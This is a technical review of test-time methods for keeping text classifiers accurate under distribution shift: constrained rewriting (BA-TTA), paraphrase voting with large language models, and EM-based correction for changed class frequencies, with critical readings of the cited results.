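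Rewriting inputs for a small classifier can be worthwhile when the classifier has learned something that is hard to put in a prompt, such as the habits of a particular site's moderators from many thousands of their decisions. The amount of labelled data needed depends on the task. According to studies cited in *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026), a fine-tuned model needs about 100 labelled examples on average to match a prompted one, but on two-class tasks it can need thousands to beat a prompt without examples. An organisation with a few hundred labelled examples and a two-class problem has little reason to build a rewriting pipeline around its classifier.

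A compromise that uses less compute is to keep the entropy threshold but drop the rewriting. The small classifier answers when it is confident, and the language model classifies the rest. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* cites a test of such a system that came within about 2% of the language model's accuracy at half its latency. O'Brien and colleagues did not try this. Their toxicity results suggest that it would do well on ToxiGen if BERT is uncertain about those texts, but badly on any attack that leaves the small classifier confident in the wrong answer.

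## Changing the style but not the meaning: BA-TTA

In-context rewriting lets the rewriter change a text's details, including some that determine its label. In May 2026, Song and colleagues published a stricter version called BA-TTA, short for background-aware test-time augmentation. It keeps the four rewrites, the frozen classifier and the single combined answer, but replaces the prompt with an instruction to change the style without changing the meaning.

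### Background features and label-relevant meaning

The distinction comes from Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, who divided the features of a text into two groups. Background features $\phi_b$, such as the genre of a film under review, are equally common in every class. Semantic features $\phi_s$, such as words of praise, are more common in some classes than in others:

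$$p(\phi_b \mid y) = p(\phi_b), \qquad p(\phi_s \mid y) \neq p(\phi_s)$$

Moving from film reviews on IMDb to book reviews on Goodreads is mostly a background shift. "Movie" becomes "book", but "best" and "beautifully" still indicate praise. A request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system is a semantic shift, because it belongs to none of the system's classes.

If the two groups are also independent of each other, Bayes' rule gives $p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y)$. The background features drop out, so an ideal classifier would give the same answer in any style and rewriting would not help. Rewriting can help only because a real classifier learns from a limited sample, in which style and label may be correlated by chance. If most of the long reviews in the training data were complaints, the classifier may treat length as evidence of a complaint.

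Arora and colleagues also measured how much a background shift hurts performance. They trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on each of three sets of positive and negative reviews and tested it on the other two. The results ranged from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 9.3, with an average loss of 3.7. T5 lost between 14 and 42 points on the sentiment sets that Song and colleagues use, so style is probably only part of the problem there. Separating style from meaning is also a simplification, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a sneering tone is part of a comment's style but also evidence that the comment is toxic.

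### How a free rewrite flips a label

Song and colleagues print the ToxiGen statement "they are taking all of our jobs". Suppose it is labeled toxic because "they" refers to immigrants. A rewriter that may change details and has 16 news-site comments to imitate could reasonably return "Robots are taking all of our jobs", which resembles a comment under a business story. The classifier labels this benign, which is correct for the rewrite but wrong for the original. If three of the four rewrites are labeled benign for the same reason, a majority vote returns "benign" regardless of how the classifier labeled the original.

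Rewriters can also soften a text without changing its subject. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, collected 23,347 sentences containing slang, slurs and other sensitive expressions. They had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one three times, with no instruction about tone, and it refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests. Ten people with a background in linguistics then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases, without knowing which was which, on a four-step scale of polite, informal, derogatory and taboo. On average, derogatory sentences moved 0.87 steps towards the polite end and taboo sentences moved 1.7 steps. A one-step shift from derogatory to informal can be enough to move a text from a toxicity filter's toxic class to its non-toxic class.

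### The two-part prompt

The BA-TTA prompt has a general part and a task-specific part. The general part names the training domain, such as Amazon reviews, and instructs the rewriter to move the text into that domain by changing only tone, register, wording and sentence structure. The task-specific part lists what must stay the same: for sentiment, the polarity, its strength and its target; for toxicity, the abusive intent, its severity and its target; and for news, the facts that determine the topic. Song and colleagues take these lists from the task definition, so a new task needs only one new clause.

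In the toxicity version, the rewriter must copy insults and slurs exactly, must not add remarks such as "this comment is offensive", and may change only punctuation, connecting words, flow and formatting. The prompt also contains 16 training examples, as the in-context rewriting prompt does.

Unlike the earlier prompt, this one reveals the classifier's task to the language model doing the rewriting. To preserve a tweet's polarity, the model has to identify it, and may then express it more plainly than the tweet did. In that case the model does some of the classifying. Song and colleagues did not test how much of their gain comes from this and how much from the change of style.

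Studies of other kinds of rewriting suggest that instructing a model to preserve meaning may not be enough. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared essays revised by people and by GPT-5-mini. Even when told to make minimal edits, the model moved the essays much further from their original meaning than people did, and mostly in the same direction. *CLEAR* (2025) tested how Llama 3.1, which Song and colleagues also use, rewrites arguments. The sentiment score fell by more than 20% in 46% of the texts and rose by more than 20% in 27%, with an overall drift towards a neutral tone. Both studies asked the models to improve the writing, which invites more change than style transfer does.

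Lost meaning is hard to detect automatically. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) found many paraphrases that scored high on BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, although their sentiment had shifted.

### Results with small rewriters

Song and colleagues tested BERT, T5 and a fine-tuned Llama 2 on the seven shifted test sets, with three rewriters small enough to run locally: Stable Beluga 2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The table shows the mean accuracy of the three classifiers, with "free" for in-context rewriting and "constrained" for BA-TTA. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

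| Test set | No rewriting | Stable Beluga 2, free | Constrained | Llama-3.1, free | Constrained | Qwen-2.5, free | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | 72.92% | 72.82% | 74.75% | 70.97% | 74.04% | 69.59% | 74.78% |
| DynaSent | 44.40% | 47.71% | 46.67% | 47.66% | 48.08% | 48.59% | 51.48% |
| SemEval | 44.75% | 45.83% | 46.67% | 45.73% | 47.26% | 46.23% | 48.79% |
| ToxiGen | 66.00% | 63.35% | 66.63% | 61.33% | 64.86% | 60.03% | 62.97% |
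| AdvCivil | 35.07% | 49.88% | 65.94% | 39.16% | 69.50% | 47.33% | 71.04% |
| ImplicitHate | 65.38% | 66.26% | 65.63% | 64.35% | 65.20% | 62.49% | 63.38% |
| AG News as posts | 88.00% | 89.98% | 90.99% | 88.84% | 90.97% | 90.96% | 90.94% |
| Mean of all seven | 59.5% | 62.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 65.7% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Mean without AdvCivil | 63.6% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 63.1% | 65.1% | 63.0% | 65.4% |

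The table's labels for the two newer rewriters, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, are probably swapped. They follow the paper's summary, but the paper's detailed results reverse them, and a separate experiment on SST-5 agrees with the detailed results. The comparison between free and constrained rewriting is the same either way.

Constrained rewriting raises the mean across the seven sets by 5.8 to 6.7 points, but AdvCivil alone accounts for more than three quarters of that. On the other six sets, the mean gain is 1.5 to 1.8 points, which is small for a method that generates four texts per input. The constraint does help on those six sets, since free rewriting with the two newer models lowers the mean below what the classifiers reach without rewriting.

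Song and colleagues compare BA-TTA with in-context rewriting, random word changes and translation into German and back, but not with plain paraphrasing without examples, which beat in-context rewriting on toxicity in the tests by O'Brien and colleagues. With the same rewriter, Stable Beluga 2, BA-TTA beats plain paraphrasing by only about 1.4 points on toxicity, for both BERT and T5, and by 0.7 to 1.4 points on sentiment and news. These figures come from separate experiments, but the comparison is reasonable because the accuracies without rewriting agree to within about 0.1 points. Most of BA-TTA's advantage over in-context rewriting on toxicity seems to come from no longer allowing the rewriter to change details, which plain paraphrasing never allowed.

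### Repairing AdvCivil

AdvCivil consists of Civil Comments with typos and distracting sentences added. According to Yuan and colleagues, its average comment has 71 words, against 51 in Civil Comments. The samples that Song and colleagues print contain "stuppid", "poinyt" and "idiiot". The underlying comments were already in the training style, so here the rewriter has to undo these changes. Song and colleagues instead describe the set as long, context-rich comments from real discussions and attribute the large gain to the amount of background that the rewriter can adjust.

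It is unclear how the rewriter makes the repair, because the prompt requires it to copy insults exactly, which would leave "idiiot" as it is. Either the rewriter corrects the spelling anyway or cleaning up the surrounding text is enough. The number of training examples in the prompt seems to matter little. With Stable Beluga 2, BERT's accuracy on AdvCivil was 68.45% with six examples, 70.75% with ten and 66.49% with sixteen. Song and colleagues did not test the prompt without examples.

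With Stable Beluga 2's constrained rewrites, BERT classifies 554 of AdvCivil's 824 comments (67.23%) correctly. Even if those include every benign comment, it must catch 60% of the toxic ones, up from at most 37% without rewriting. Its overall accuracy is still below the 82% from labeling every comment toxic.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for BA-TTA's advantage over free rewriting on AdvCivil. With Stable Beluga 2 as the rewriter, the running text reports gains of 18.69 points for T5, 24.15 for BERT and 19.06 for Llama 2, while the detailed table reports 14.69, 14.44 and 19.06. The text's accuracy for BERT, 76.94%, is the result with GPT-4o as the rewriter, and its accuracy for T5 is that of one of the newer small models. The table is more credible because its three accuracies average to the 65.94% in the summary.

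### GPT-4o as the rewriter

To estimate how much a stronger rewriter would add, Song and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o. T5's results were as follows.

| Test set | No rewriting | Free | Constrained | Gain from constrained rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | 76.12% | 73.69% | 76.77% | +0.65 |
| DynaSent | 47.73% | 54.86% | 61.67% | +13.94 |
| SemEval | 50.07% | 50.32% | 58.15% | +8.08 |
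| ToxiGen | 65.78% | 58.47% | 67.58% | +1.80 |
| AdvCivil | 46.97% | 53.52% | 84.22% | +37.25 |
| ImplicitHate | 62.07% | 61.00% | 62.07% | 0.00 |
| AG News as posts | 88.40% | 91.30% | 91.30% | +2.90 |
| Mean | 62.45% | 63.31% | 71.68% | +9.23 |

The gains in the last column average 9.23 points over the seven sets, but AdvCivil accounts for 58% of the total (37.25 of 64.62 points). Without AdvCivil, the mean gain over no rewriting falls to 4.56 points, which is still much better than the small rewriters' results. Measured from free rewriting, the mean gain over all seven sets is 8.37 points and AdvCivil's share is 52%. T5's 84.22% is the only AdvCivil result in the paper that beats the all-toxic rule.

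Most of the remaining gain comes from DynaSent and SemEval. This may be because GPT-4o understands tweets and deliberately difficult sentences better than T5 does, and passes on their meaning in plainer words. Having GPT-4o classify the texts itself would help test this, but Song and colleagues do not report doing so. Even with GPT-4o's help, T5 averages 65.5% on the three shifted sentiment sets, compared with 90% on Amazon reviews. Less than a quarter of the original gap has closed. Unless GPT-4o is poor at imitating product reviews, something other than style must account for most of the remaining gap.

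Song and colleagues conclude that a small local rewriter provides most of the benefit of GPT-4o. Their comparison favours the small models because it uses the best of the three for each classifier and test set, a choice an operator can't make without labels. GPT-4o also appears to have rewritten only samples of two sets. All its ImplicitHate accuracies are multiples of 1/1,500 and all its news accuracies are multiples of 1/1,000, although the full sets have 21,480 and 7,600 texts. The differences of up to about two points between GPT-4o and the small models on those sets may be due to sampling. On SST-5, the paper's text puts T5's best result with a local rewriter 1.22 points behind its GPT-4o result, but the table shows it 1.22 points ahead.

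The size of the rewriter matters most on DynaSent and SemEval, where GPT-4o leads the best small model by 4 to 10 points. Lower numerical precision seems to matter less. Storing Llama-3.1-8B's weights in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory they need, changed accuracy on SST-5 by +1.40 points for T5, −0.47 for BERT and −0.66 for Llama 2. The set has only about 1,070 sentences, so 1.40 points is about 15 of them. Song and colleagues call this test a proof of concept and ran it on no other dataset.

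### Failures on short and implicit texts

On ToxiGen, constrained rewriting barely helps with Stable Beluga 2 (66.63% against 66.00%) and hurts with the two newer small models (64.86% and 62.97%). It beats free rewriting in every case, so the constraint prevents some of the damage. The difference is clearest with GPT-4o, whose free rewrites cut all three classifiers to about 58%, while its constrained rewrites left them where they started, between 65% and 68%. Constrained rewriting doesn't help the classifier recognise hostility it missed in the original statement, because the rewrite keeps the same meaning.

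Implicit meaning explains the weak results on ToxiGen and ImplicitHate better than text length does. When no single word is insulting, an instruction to copy toxic words exactly does not preserve the insult. Song and colleagues attribute the results to length, because a short statement has little background to adjust and a small change of wording can alter its meaning. The statements average 19 and 17 words. But according to Yuan and colleagues, the sentiment sets are just as short, with averages of 14 words for DynaSent, 19 for SST-5 and 20 for SemEval, and constrained rewriting improves accuracy on all three.

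The paper also lists six texts that a classifier labeled correctly before rewriting and incorrectly afterwards. All six look like tweets from the sentiment task. A tweet about the Nirvana song "Stay Away" became advice to "steer clear of this album", because the rewriter treated the title as a command. A report that the Nigerian army had cut off Boko Haram's food supply became a remark about what a product's package includes. A tweet about a footballer's tight calf became a statement that a product had "arrived with a slight defect".

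The last two show a conflict inside the prompt. The rewrite must be an Amazon review and keep the same target, but a footballer's calf is not an Amazon product. The rewriter kept the domain but not the target, turning a neutral sports update into a complaint. A less specific instruction, such as one for plain and complete sentences, would avoid the conflict, though Song and colleagues did not try one. The problem would be worse with classifiers trained on a narrow domain.

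### Running time and ordinary inputs

Song and colleagues claim "reduced computational overhead" in the abstract, but BA-TTA is slower than in-context rewriting in their measurements. On SST-5 with Llama-3.1-8B, it takes 2.60 seconds per input against 2.18, or 19% longer. On AdvCivil with Qwen-2.5-7B, it takes 5.63 seconds against 5.01, or 12% longer. They attribute part of the difference to slightly longer rewrites. They argue that BA-TTA reduces computation because its rewrites are more faithful, so it doesn't need many of them, but they use four rewrites for both methods and report no test with fewer.

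Song and colleagues also don't report in-distribution accuracy after rewriting; their figures for Amazon reviews and Civil Comments are for the classifiers alone. A deployed classifier receives ordinary inputs too, and in-context rewriting made T5 less accurate on ordinary news stories. If half the traffic were in-distribution, a loss of 1.5 to 1.8 points on that half would cancel BA-TTA's average gain on the six sets other than AdvCivil.

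An operator could try to rewrite only the unfamiliar inputs. Arora and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2, on in-distribution text and used its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, to detect unfamiliar texts. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar text ranks as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50% is guessing. For shifts between kinds of reviews, perplexity scored 78% to 99%, compared with 58% to 86% for the classifier's own confidence. But on sentence pairs with a spelling error in one word, perplexity scored 44%. A filter like this would send film reviews to the rewriter but might miss lightly misspelled abuse, which is where rewriting helps most.

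### Editing one known feature

BA-TTA changes the whole style of a text because nobody has identified which part of the style misleads the classifier. When the misleading feature is known, a method can change only that feature. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) does this for shortcuts, which are features that went with the label in training but may not in use. An auxiliary model writes one version of the text for each value of the shortcut and leaves everything else alone. The frozen classifier scores every version, and the final prediction is a weighted average of the scores.

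One of their tasks is to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the shortcut. In their model of the problem, the score for a version with shortcut value $s$ is the correct score plus a constant:

$$\log\frac{p_s}{1-p_s} = \log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} + \lambda(s), \qquad \lambda(s) = \log\frac{P(s \mid \text{attorney})}{P(s \mid \text{paralegal})}$$

Here $p_s$ is the classifier's probability of "attorney" for that version and $p^*$ is the probability based on the job description alone. Suppose 95% of the attorneys in the training data were men and 95% of the paralegals were women, and the job description in a biography supports a probability of 80% for "attorney", or odds of 4 to 1. The version about a man gets odds of $4 \times 19 = 76$ to 1, a probability of 99%. The version about a woman gets odds of 4 to 19, a probability of 17%. The plain average of the two probabilities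 is 58%, whether the original biography was about a man or a woman.

The average always rises with $p^*$, so it ranks biographies correctly, but 58% is the wrong probability. Weights that depend on the text can correct the probability. Matton and colleagues estimate these weights from the probability the language model assigns to each version, and use checks that need no labels to decide when to use the plain average instead.

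The formula also shows a problem with rewriting everything in one style. If every biography were rewritten to be about a man, $\lambda$ would remain and every score would be too high. Rewriting a text in the training style removes a classifier's bias only if that style doesn't itself favour a class.

Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six language models on data with a 95% association and reversed it in the test data. The chance that a model ranked a random attorney above a random paralegal was 27% without correction and 91% with the plain average, compared with 94% for models trained on balanced data. For the same six models without fine-tuning, it rose only from 76% to 79%, so the large gain depends on a shortcut that the experimenters built into the training data. The method also assumes that the editor changes only the shortcut. Claude Opus made the gender edits, which mostly involve names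 and pronouns. These are far easier to change cleanly than the tone of a comment.

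## Voting over paraphrases when the classifier is a large language model

A large language model that classifies text can also write its own paraphrases, so it needs no separate rewriter. Falcon-7b lost accuracy when O'Brien and colleagues gave it rewritten inputs, but it barely worked as a classifier on two of their three tasks. In August 2026, Kozodoi and colleagues at Amazon Web Services ran a better test with Claude 4.5 Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. They asked what should differ between calls if an operator can make a few extra calls per input.

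### Self-consistency and paraphrase voting

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced self-consistency, a method that sends the model the same prompt several times and takes the most common answer. The model writes out its reasoning before answering and picks its words partly at random, so both the reasoning and the answer can differ between runs.

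Paraphrase voting also varies the prompt. In one call, the model writes $k$ versions of the question that keep its meaning, answer options and format instructions. It then answers each version in a separate call, and the most common answer is the final answer. Before this study, *PAG-LLM* used the idea for intent classification, which sorts requests by what the user wants. *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing* (2023) tried it on seven older models. Three small models gained accuracy, a fourth gained when the paraphrases were good enough, and the other three got worse.

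Kozodoi and colleagues compared both methods with spelling noise, which swaps, inserts or deletes letters in about 5% of words, up to ten changes per question. For questions with pictures, they also rotated the image by up to three degrees and shifted its brightness and contrast by up to 5%.

All the methods sample at a temperature of 0.75. Paraphrase voting therefore includes the varied reasoning that self-consistency relies on, and comparing the two at the same $k$ shows what the new wording adds. The only extra call paraphrase voting needs is the one that writes the paraphrases.

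The budgets are less closely matched in the headline results. Kozodoi and colleagues used a held-out sample to choose $k$ from 2, 4 and 6 separately for each method and benchmark, so the results show each method at its best setting. An operator would need labelled data to do the same.

The paper is also unclear about how many votes a given $k$ means. Its formula uses $k$ votes, but an appendix uses $k+1$, which includes the answer to the original question. The appendix is probably right, because $k=2$ was the best setting for four of the 18 combinations of method and benchmark. If $k=2$ meant only two votes, with ties broken at random, voting would on average be exactly as accurate as a single vote.

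### Results on six benchmarks

The study used 400 questions from each of six benchmarks. MMLU tests knowledge in 57 subjects, MMMLU is its translation into 14 languages, and MMMU has questions about images. Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions written by experts, and Math500 has mathematics problems. IMDB, where the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, is the only ordinary text-classification benchmark.

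| Method | Mean gain over a single call | 95% interval | Questions with split votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase voting | +1.80 points | 0.88 to 2.71 | 27.4% |
| Spelling noise | +1.25 points | 0.25 to 2.21 | 37.8% |
| Self-consistency | +0.92 points | 0.04 to 1.79 | 22.8% |

The last column is for $k=4$ and leaves out IMDB, where the answers almost never differed.

Over 2,400 questions, paraphrase voting produced about 43 more correct answers than single calls, and self-consistency about 22 more. The difference between the two methods is statistically significant but not much larger than the variation between runs. In a separate comparison of rephrasing models, the same paraphrase-voting setup scored 81.70% rather than 82.50% on MMMLU, and 67.56% rather than 68.09% on MMMU. Using a larger Claude model to write the paraphrases gave no reliable benefit in that comparison.

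Kozodoi and colleagues show the IMDB gain only in a chart, but the accuracy can be calculated from the standard deviations they print. If each answer is scored as 1 or 0, answers with accuracy $p$ have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The standard deviation is 22.80% for single calls, which implies an accuracy of 94.5%, and 20.73% for each of the three voting methods, which implies 95.5%.

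Voting raised the number of correct reviews from 378 to 382 out of 400. Even if it made no correct answer wrong, a net change of four reviews in either direction would happen by chance one time in eight. In the separate comparison, paraphrase voting scored 95.10% on IMDB, which would cut the gain to 0.6 points. On the one task that resembles a deployed classifier's work, there is no good evidence that paraphrasing beats the methods that need less computation, or that any of them helps.

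For IMDB, it is also unclear whether the model paraphrased the review or only the instruction, because Kozodoi and colleagues do not report this. The rephrasing prompt gives the model both together as one "question", so it could have done either. Rewriting the review would bring back the risk of changing its sentiment.

### Why more disagreement is not more useful

A vote can change the result only on inputs where the answers differ, but more disagreement does not always bring a larger gain. Spelling noise splits the votes on 37.8% of questions and paraphrasing on 27.4%, yet paraphrasing gains more. The difference in how often the votes split is largest on Math500, where spelling noise splits them on 38.0% of questions and paraphrasing on 8.3%.

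*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) sets out a formula by Brown and Kuncheva that explains how this can happen. For two classes, it amounts to

$$e_{\text{vote}} = \bar e - g + b$$

where $e_{\text{vote}}$ is the error rate of the majority and $\bar e$ is the average error rate of the individual votes. Of all the votes cast, $g$ is the share that were wrong and outvoted, and $b$ is the share that were right and outvoted. Brown and Kuncheva call the two kinds of disagreement good and bad diversity.

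Suppose a model votes five times on each of four film reviews. The numbers below are invented.

| | Paraphrases | Spelling noise |
|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | 5 of 5 votes right | 4 of 5 votes right |
| Review 2 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Review 3 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Review 4 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Reviews with split votes | 2 | 4 |
| Error rate of single votes, $\bar e$ | 40% | 50% |
| Wrong votes outvoted, $g$ | 15% | 15% |
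| Right votes outvoted, $b$ | 0% | 15% |
| Error rate of the majority | 25% | 50% |

Spelling noise split the votes on every review, but the majority vote was no more accurate than a single vote. The noise made individual answers less accurate, and half of the outvoted answers were correct.

The paper's worked example has the same problem. One MMLU question consists of the fragment "Tariffs and quotas" and four options. Haiku chose the wrong option for the original and for two equally vague paraphrases, but the right one for two paraphrases that asked about the quantity sold at home. The paper reports that the right option wins the vote, but by its printed answers the wrong one wins three to two, so voting discards the benefit of the better wording.

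Voting also makes a model's usual answer more likely to be the final one, whether or not that answer is right. With five independent votes on a two-class question, the majority is right 68% of the time if each vote has a 60% chance of being right, but only 32% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting hurts on 198 graduate-level science questions. Compared with a single answer, a vote over 64 answers lowered the chance of being correct on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy improved a lot on a minority of questions. These are small models on very hard questions, so the rates would be much lower for film reviews. But a deployed classifier has the same problem with any kind of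 text it systematically misclassifies.

Agreement between the votes doesn't reveal these cases. On the questions where Llama's 64 answers agreed most, the most common answer was right only 28.6% of the time, less often than on the questions where they agreed least. Kozodoi and colleagues also warn against treating the result of a vote as a calibrated confidence.

### Larger models and more votes

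Kozodoi and colleagues repeated the MMMLU test with the two larger Claude 4.5 models, Sonnet and Opus.

| Model | Single call | Self-consistency | Spelling noise | Paraphrase voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 79.75% | 81.00% | 81.25% | 82.50% |
| Sonnet | 85.50% | 86.75% | 86.75% | 87.50% |
| Opus | 88.25% | 88.25% | 87.00% | 88.50% |

Paraphrase voting improves Haiku by 2.75 points but Opus by only 0.25, which is one question out of 400. Spelling noise makes Opus worse. A single call to Sonnet beats Haiku with paraphrase voting by three points, so voting is a poor substitute for a better model. *A Simple Ensemble Strategy for LLM Inference* (2025) reports a more favourable result on restaurant reviews, where repeated sampling let a medium-sized model match a 70-billion-parameter one in less than half the processing time. Repeated sampling is more likely to close the gap when the two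 models already perform similarly.

Adding more votes soon stops improving accuracy. In tests with up to ten paraphrases on Math500, accuracy peaked at five and varied by at most a point between settings. Self-consistency kept improving up to ten samples, where it nearly matched paraphrase voting.

The gains are even smaller for stronger models. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, drew up to 20 answers per question from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and had another model pick the most consistent one. Accuracy on questions that require combining facts from several documents rose by 0.4 percentage points, or one question out of 250. Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 98% to 99.6% with 15 answers per problem, at about 15 times the cost.

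### Gain per extra call

Kozodoi and colleagues report that voting adds two to six times the cost of a single call, and acknowledge that a gain of one or two points may not justify it. In their measurements, paraphrase voting gains about 1.9 times as much accuracy per extra call as self-consistency, and 1.5 times as much per dollar.

The gains look less attractive when compared with the number of extra model calls. With $k=4$ and the original question included, each input needs five extra calls, four for the additional answers and one to write the paraphrases. That is about 280 extra calls for each additional correct answer at the average gain of 1.80 points, and 500 at the IMDB gain of one point. The paraphrasing call takes little compute for a one-line exam question, but for a long review the model may have to write out four new reviews.

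They advise using paraphrase voting when a single call is right 40 to 80% of the time and a stronger model is unavailable or too expensive. They suggest starting with $k=4$ and having the same model write the paraphrases. Accuracy on IMDB is 94.5%, which is outside that range, as many sentiment and spam filters would be. Following the advice also requires knowing the single-call accuracy, which an operator with unlabelled, unfamiliar text does not know.

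Stopping early when the first votes agree reduces the number of model calls. Bahuguna drew eight answers, accepted the most common one if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise continued to 64. This did not raise accuracy, which stayed within 0.2 points of always drawing 64, but it used 63% of the calls for Qwen and 71% for Llama.

Extra calls can also go to different models, whose mistakes may overlap less than those of one model called repeatedly. In *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026) choose each call based on the answers so far. On seven classification tasks, this gave a better trade-off between cost and accuracy than choosing one model per input or passing inputs along a fixed chain of models.

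### Sensitivity to wording and shifted text

None of Kozodoi and colleagues' six benchmarks separates inputs that resemble the model's training data from inputs that don't. IMDB has been public since 2011, and Haiku may well have been trained on some of its reviews. The translated questions in MMMLU come closest to a shift from the training data, and Haiku's gain there is above average, but the results pool all 14 languages. The gain of 1.80 points is therefore evidence that Haiku's answers depend on wording, but not that voting protects accuracy when inputs differ from the training data.

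Dependence on wording is a problem for a classifier, but reducing it does not necessarily raise accuracy. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, varied the spacing, capitalisation and punctuation of prompts. On ten tasks, a majority vote over formats reduced the gap between GPT-4.1's best and worst format from 3.2 to 1.8 points, and DeepSeek V3's from 4.5 to 2.8. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 points for each. Voting still helps an operator who has no labels for finding the best format, because it avoids the worst. With smaller models, averaging the probabilities over formats lowered accuracy, since one bad format could drag down the average.

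The best recent evidence on large models and shifted text comes from *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026), which did not test voting. The study sorted social-media texts from ten datasets in five languages into joy, sadness, anger and fear, and scored each system by macro-F1, the average of the four classes' F-scores. One fine-tuned encoder lost 16.3 points when tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, and a second lost 9.5. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model given only a prompt, beat these transferred encoders by 15.3 and 8.5 points and came within about a point of encoders trained and tested on the same dataset. Jev did equally well. An organisation whose small classifier fails on new text would probably gain far more from replacing it with a current large model than from voting.

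Piccolo and colleagues also ran each system with four wordings of the question, each with the options in a different order. GPT-6 Luna's score had a standard deviation of 1.3 points across the wordings. After a second run of every wording, they attributed 0.8 points to the prompt and 0.9 to random variation between runs. A 2-billion-weight Qwen model had a standard deviation of 7.3 points, largely because it favoured whichever option came first. Averaging over option orders can reduce this bias, so the small model has much more to gain than GPT-6 Luna from a vote over prompts. These tests varied only the question, not the texts, so GPT-6 Luna could still be sensitive to how a post is phrased.

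Some errors persist under any wording. On GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments, GPT-6 Luna scored 21.5 points below an encoder trained on that dataset. Jev labelled 306 of the 2,034 "joy" comments as anger and 169 as sadness. Piccolo and colleagues suspect that the definitions differ, because the dataset's "joy" label combines many more specific positive emotions and may not match the everyday meaning. If they are right, this is concept shift, and a model that applies the everyday meaning will tend to make the same mistake on every paraphrase.

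## Correcting for changed class frequencies: the EM method on a hosted decision model

Rewriting and voting change what a classifier reads, so they don't help with label shift, where each kind of text looks the same as before but arrives in a different proportion. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, describe a bank that sorts customer messages automatically and sends a message to a person whenever the classifier is less than 90% confident. Normally one message in ten is a complaint, but after a service outage four in ten are. The bank can correct for this with a short calculation on the classifier's output probabilities, without access to the weights or extra calls to the model.

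### Deriving the correction

Let $\pi(y)$ be the old frequency of class $y$ and $q(y)$ the new one. The classifier's output $p(y \mid x)$ is right for the old frequencies. Bayes' rule turns it into the probability of the text within a class:

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,p(x)}{\pi(y)}$$

The same rule holds after the change, with new probabilities $p'$ and the new frequency:

$$p'(x \mid y) = \frac{p'(y \mid x)\,p'(x)}{q(y)}$$

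Under label shift the texts within a class stay the same, so the two right-hand sides are equal. Solving for the probability the bank wants gives

$$p'(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x)}{p'(x)} \cdot \frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}\; p(y \mid x)$$

The fraction $p(x)/p'(x)$ is the same for every class, so it cancels when the results are rescaled to add up to one. The correction therefore multiplies each class's probability by the class's new frequency divided by its old one, then rescales.

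If the classifier gives a message a 50% chance of being a complaint, the weight for complaint becomes $0.5 \times 0.4/0.1 = 2.00$ and the weight for non-complaint becomes $0.5 \times 0.6/0.9 \approx 0.33$. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives a complaint probability of $2.00/2.33$, or 86%.

With two classes, the correction multiplies the odds of every message by the same number, here 6. The messages stay in the same order, but the score at which "complaint" becomes the more likely answer drops from 0.50 to 0.14. The correction also changes which messages a person should see. A message scored 0.60 rises to 0.90, so the bank can now handle it automatically as a complaint. A message scored 0.05 was previously classed as something else with 95% confidence, but its corrected probability of being a complaint is 24%, so it should now go to a person.

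The same arithmetic applies to the toxicity filters in the earlier sections, which were trained on balanced classes although only 8% of Civil Comments are toxic. If a filter's probabilities are right for balanced data, it should call a comment toxic only when the score is above 0.92. A site that knows from past moderation how common abuse is can set its threshold this way immediately.

### Estimating the new frequencies without labels

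The bank needs the new frequencies to correct the probabilities, but it usually doesn't know them, and it needs the corrected probabilities to estimate them. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) solves this with expectation maximisation (EM), a general method that alternates between two estimates until they stop changing.

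EM starts from the old frequencies, $q^{(0)} = \pi$. The expectation step corrects the probabilities of all $n$ new messages with the current estimate:

$$\tilde p^{(t)}(y \mid x_i) = \frac{p(y \mid x_i)\,q^{(t)}(y)/\pi(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x_i)\,q^{(t)}(y')/\pi(y')}$$

The maximisation step averages the corrected probabilities to get the next estimate:

$$q^{(t+1)}(y) = \frac{\tilde p^{(t)}(y \mid x_1) + \dots + \tilde p^{(t)}(y \mid x_n)}{n}$$

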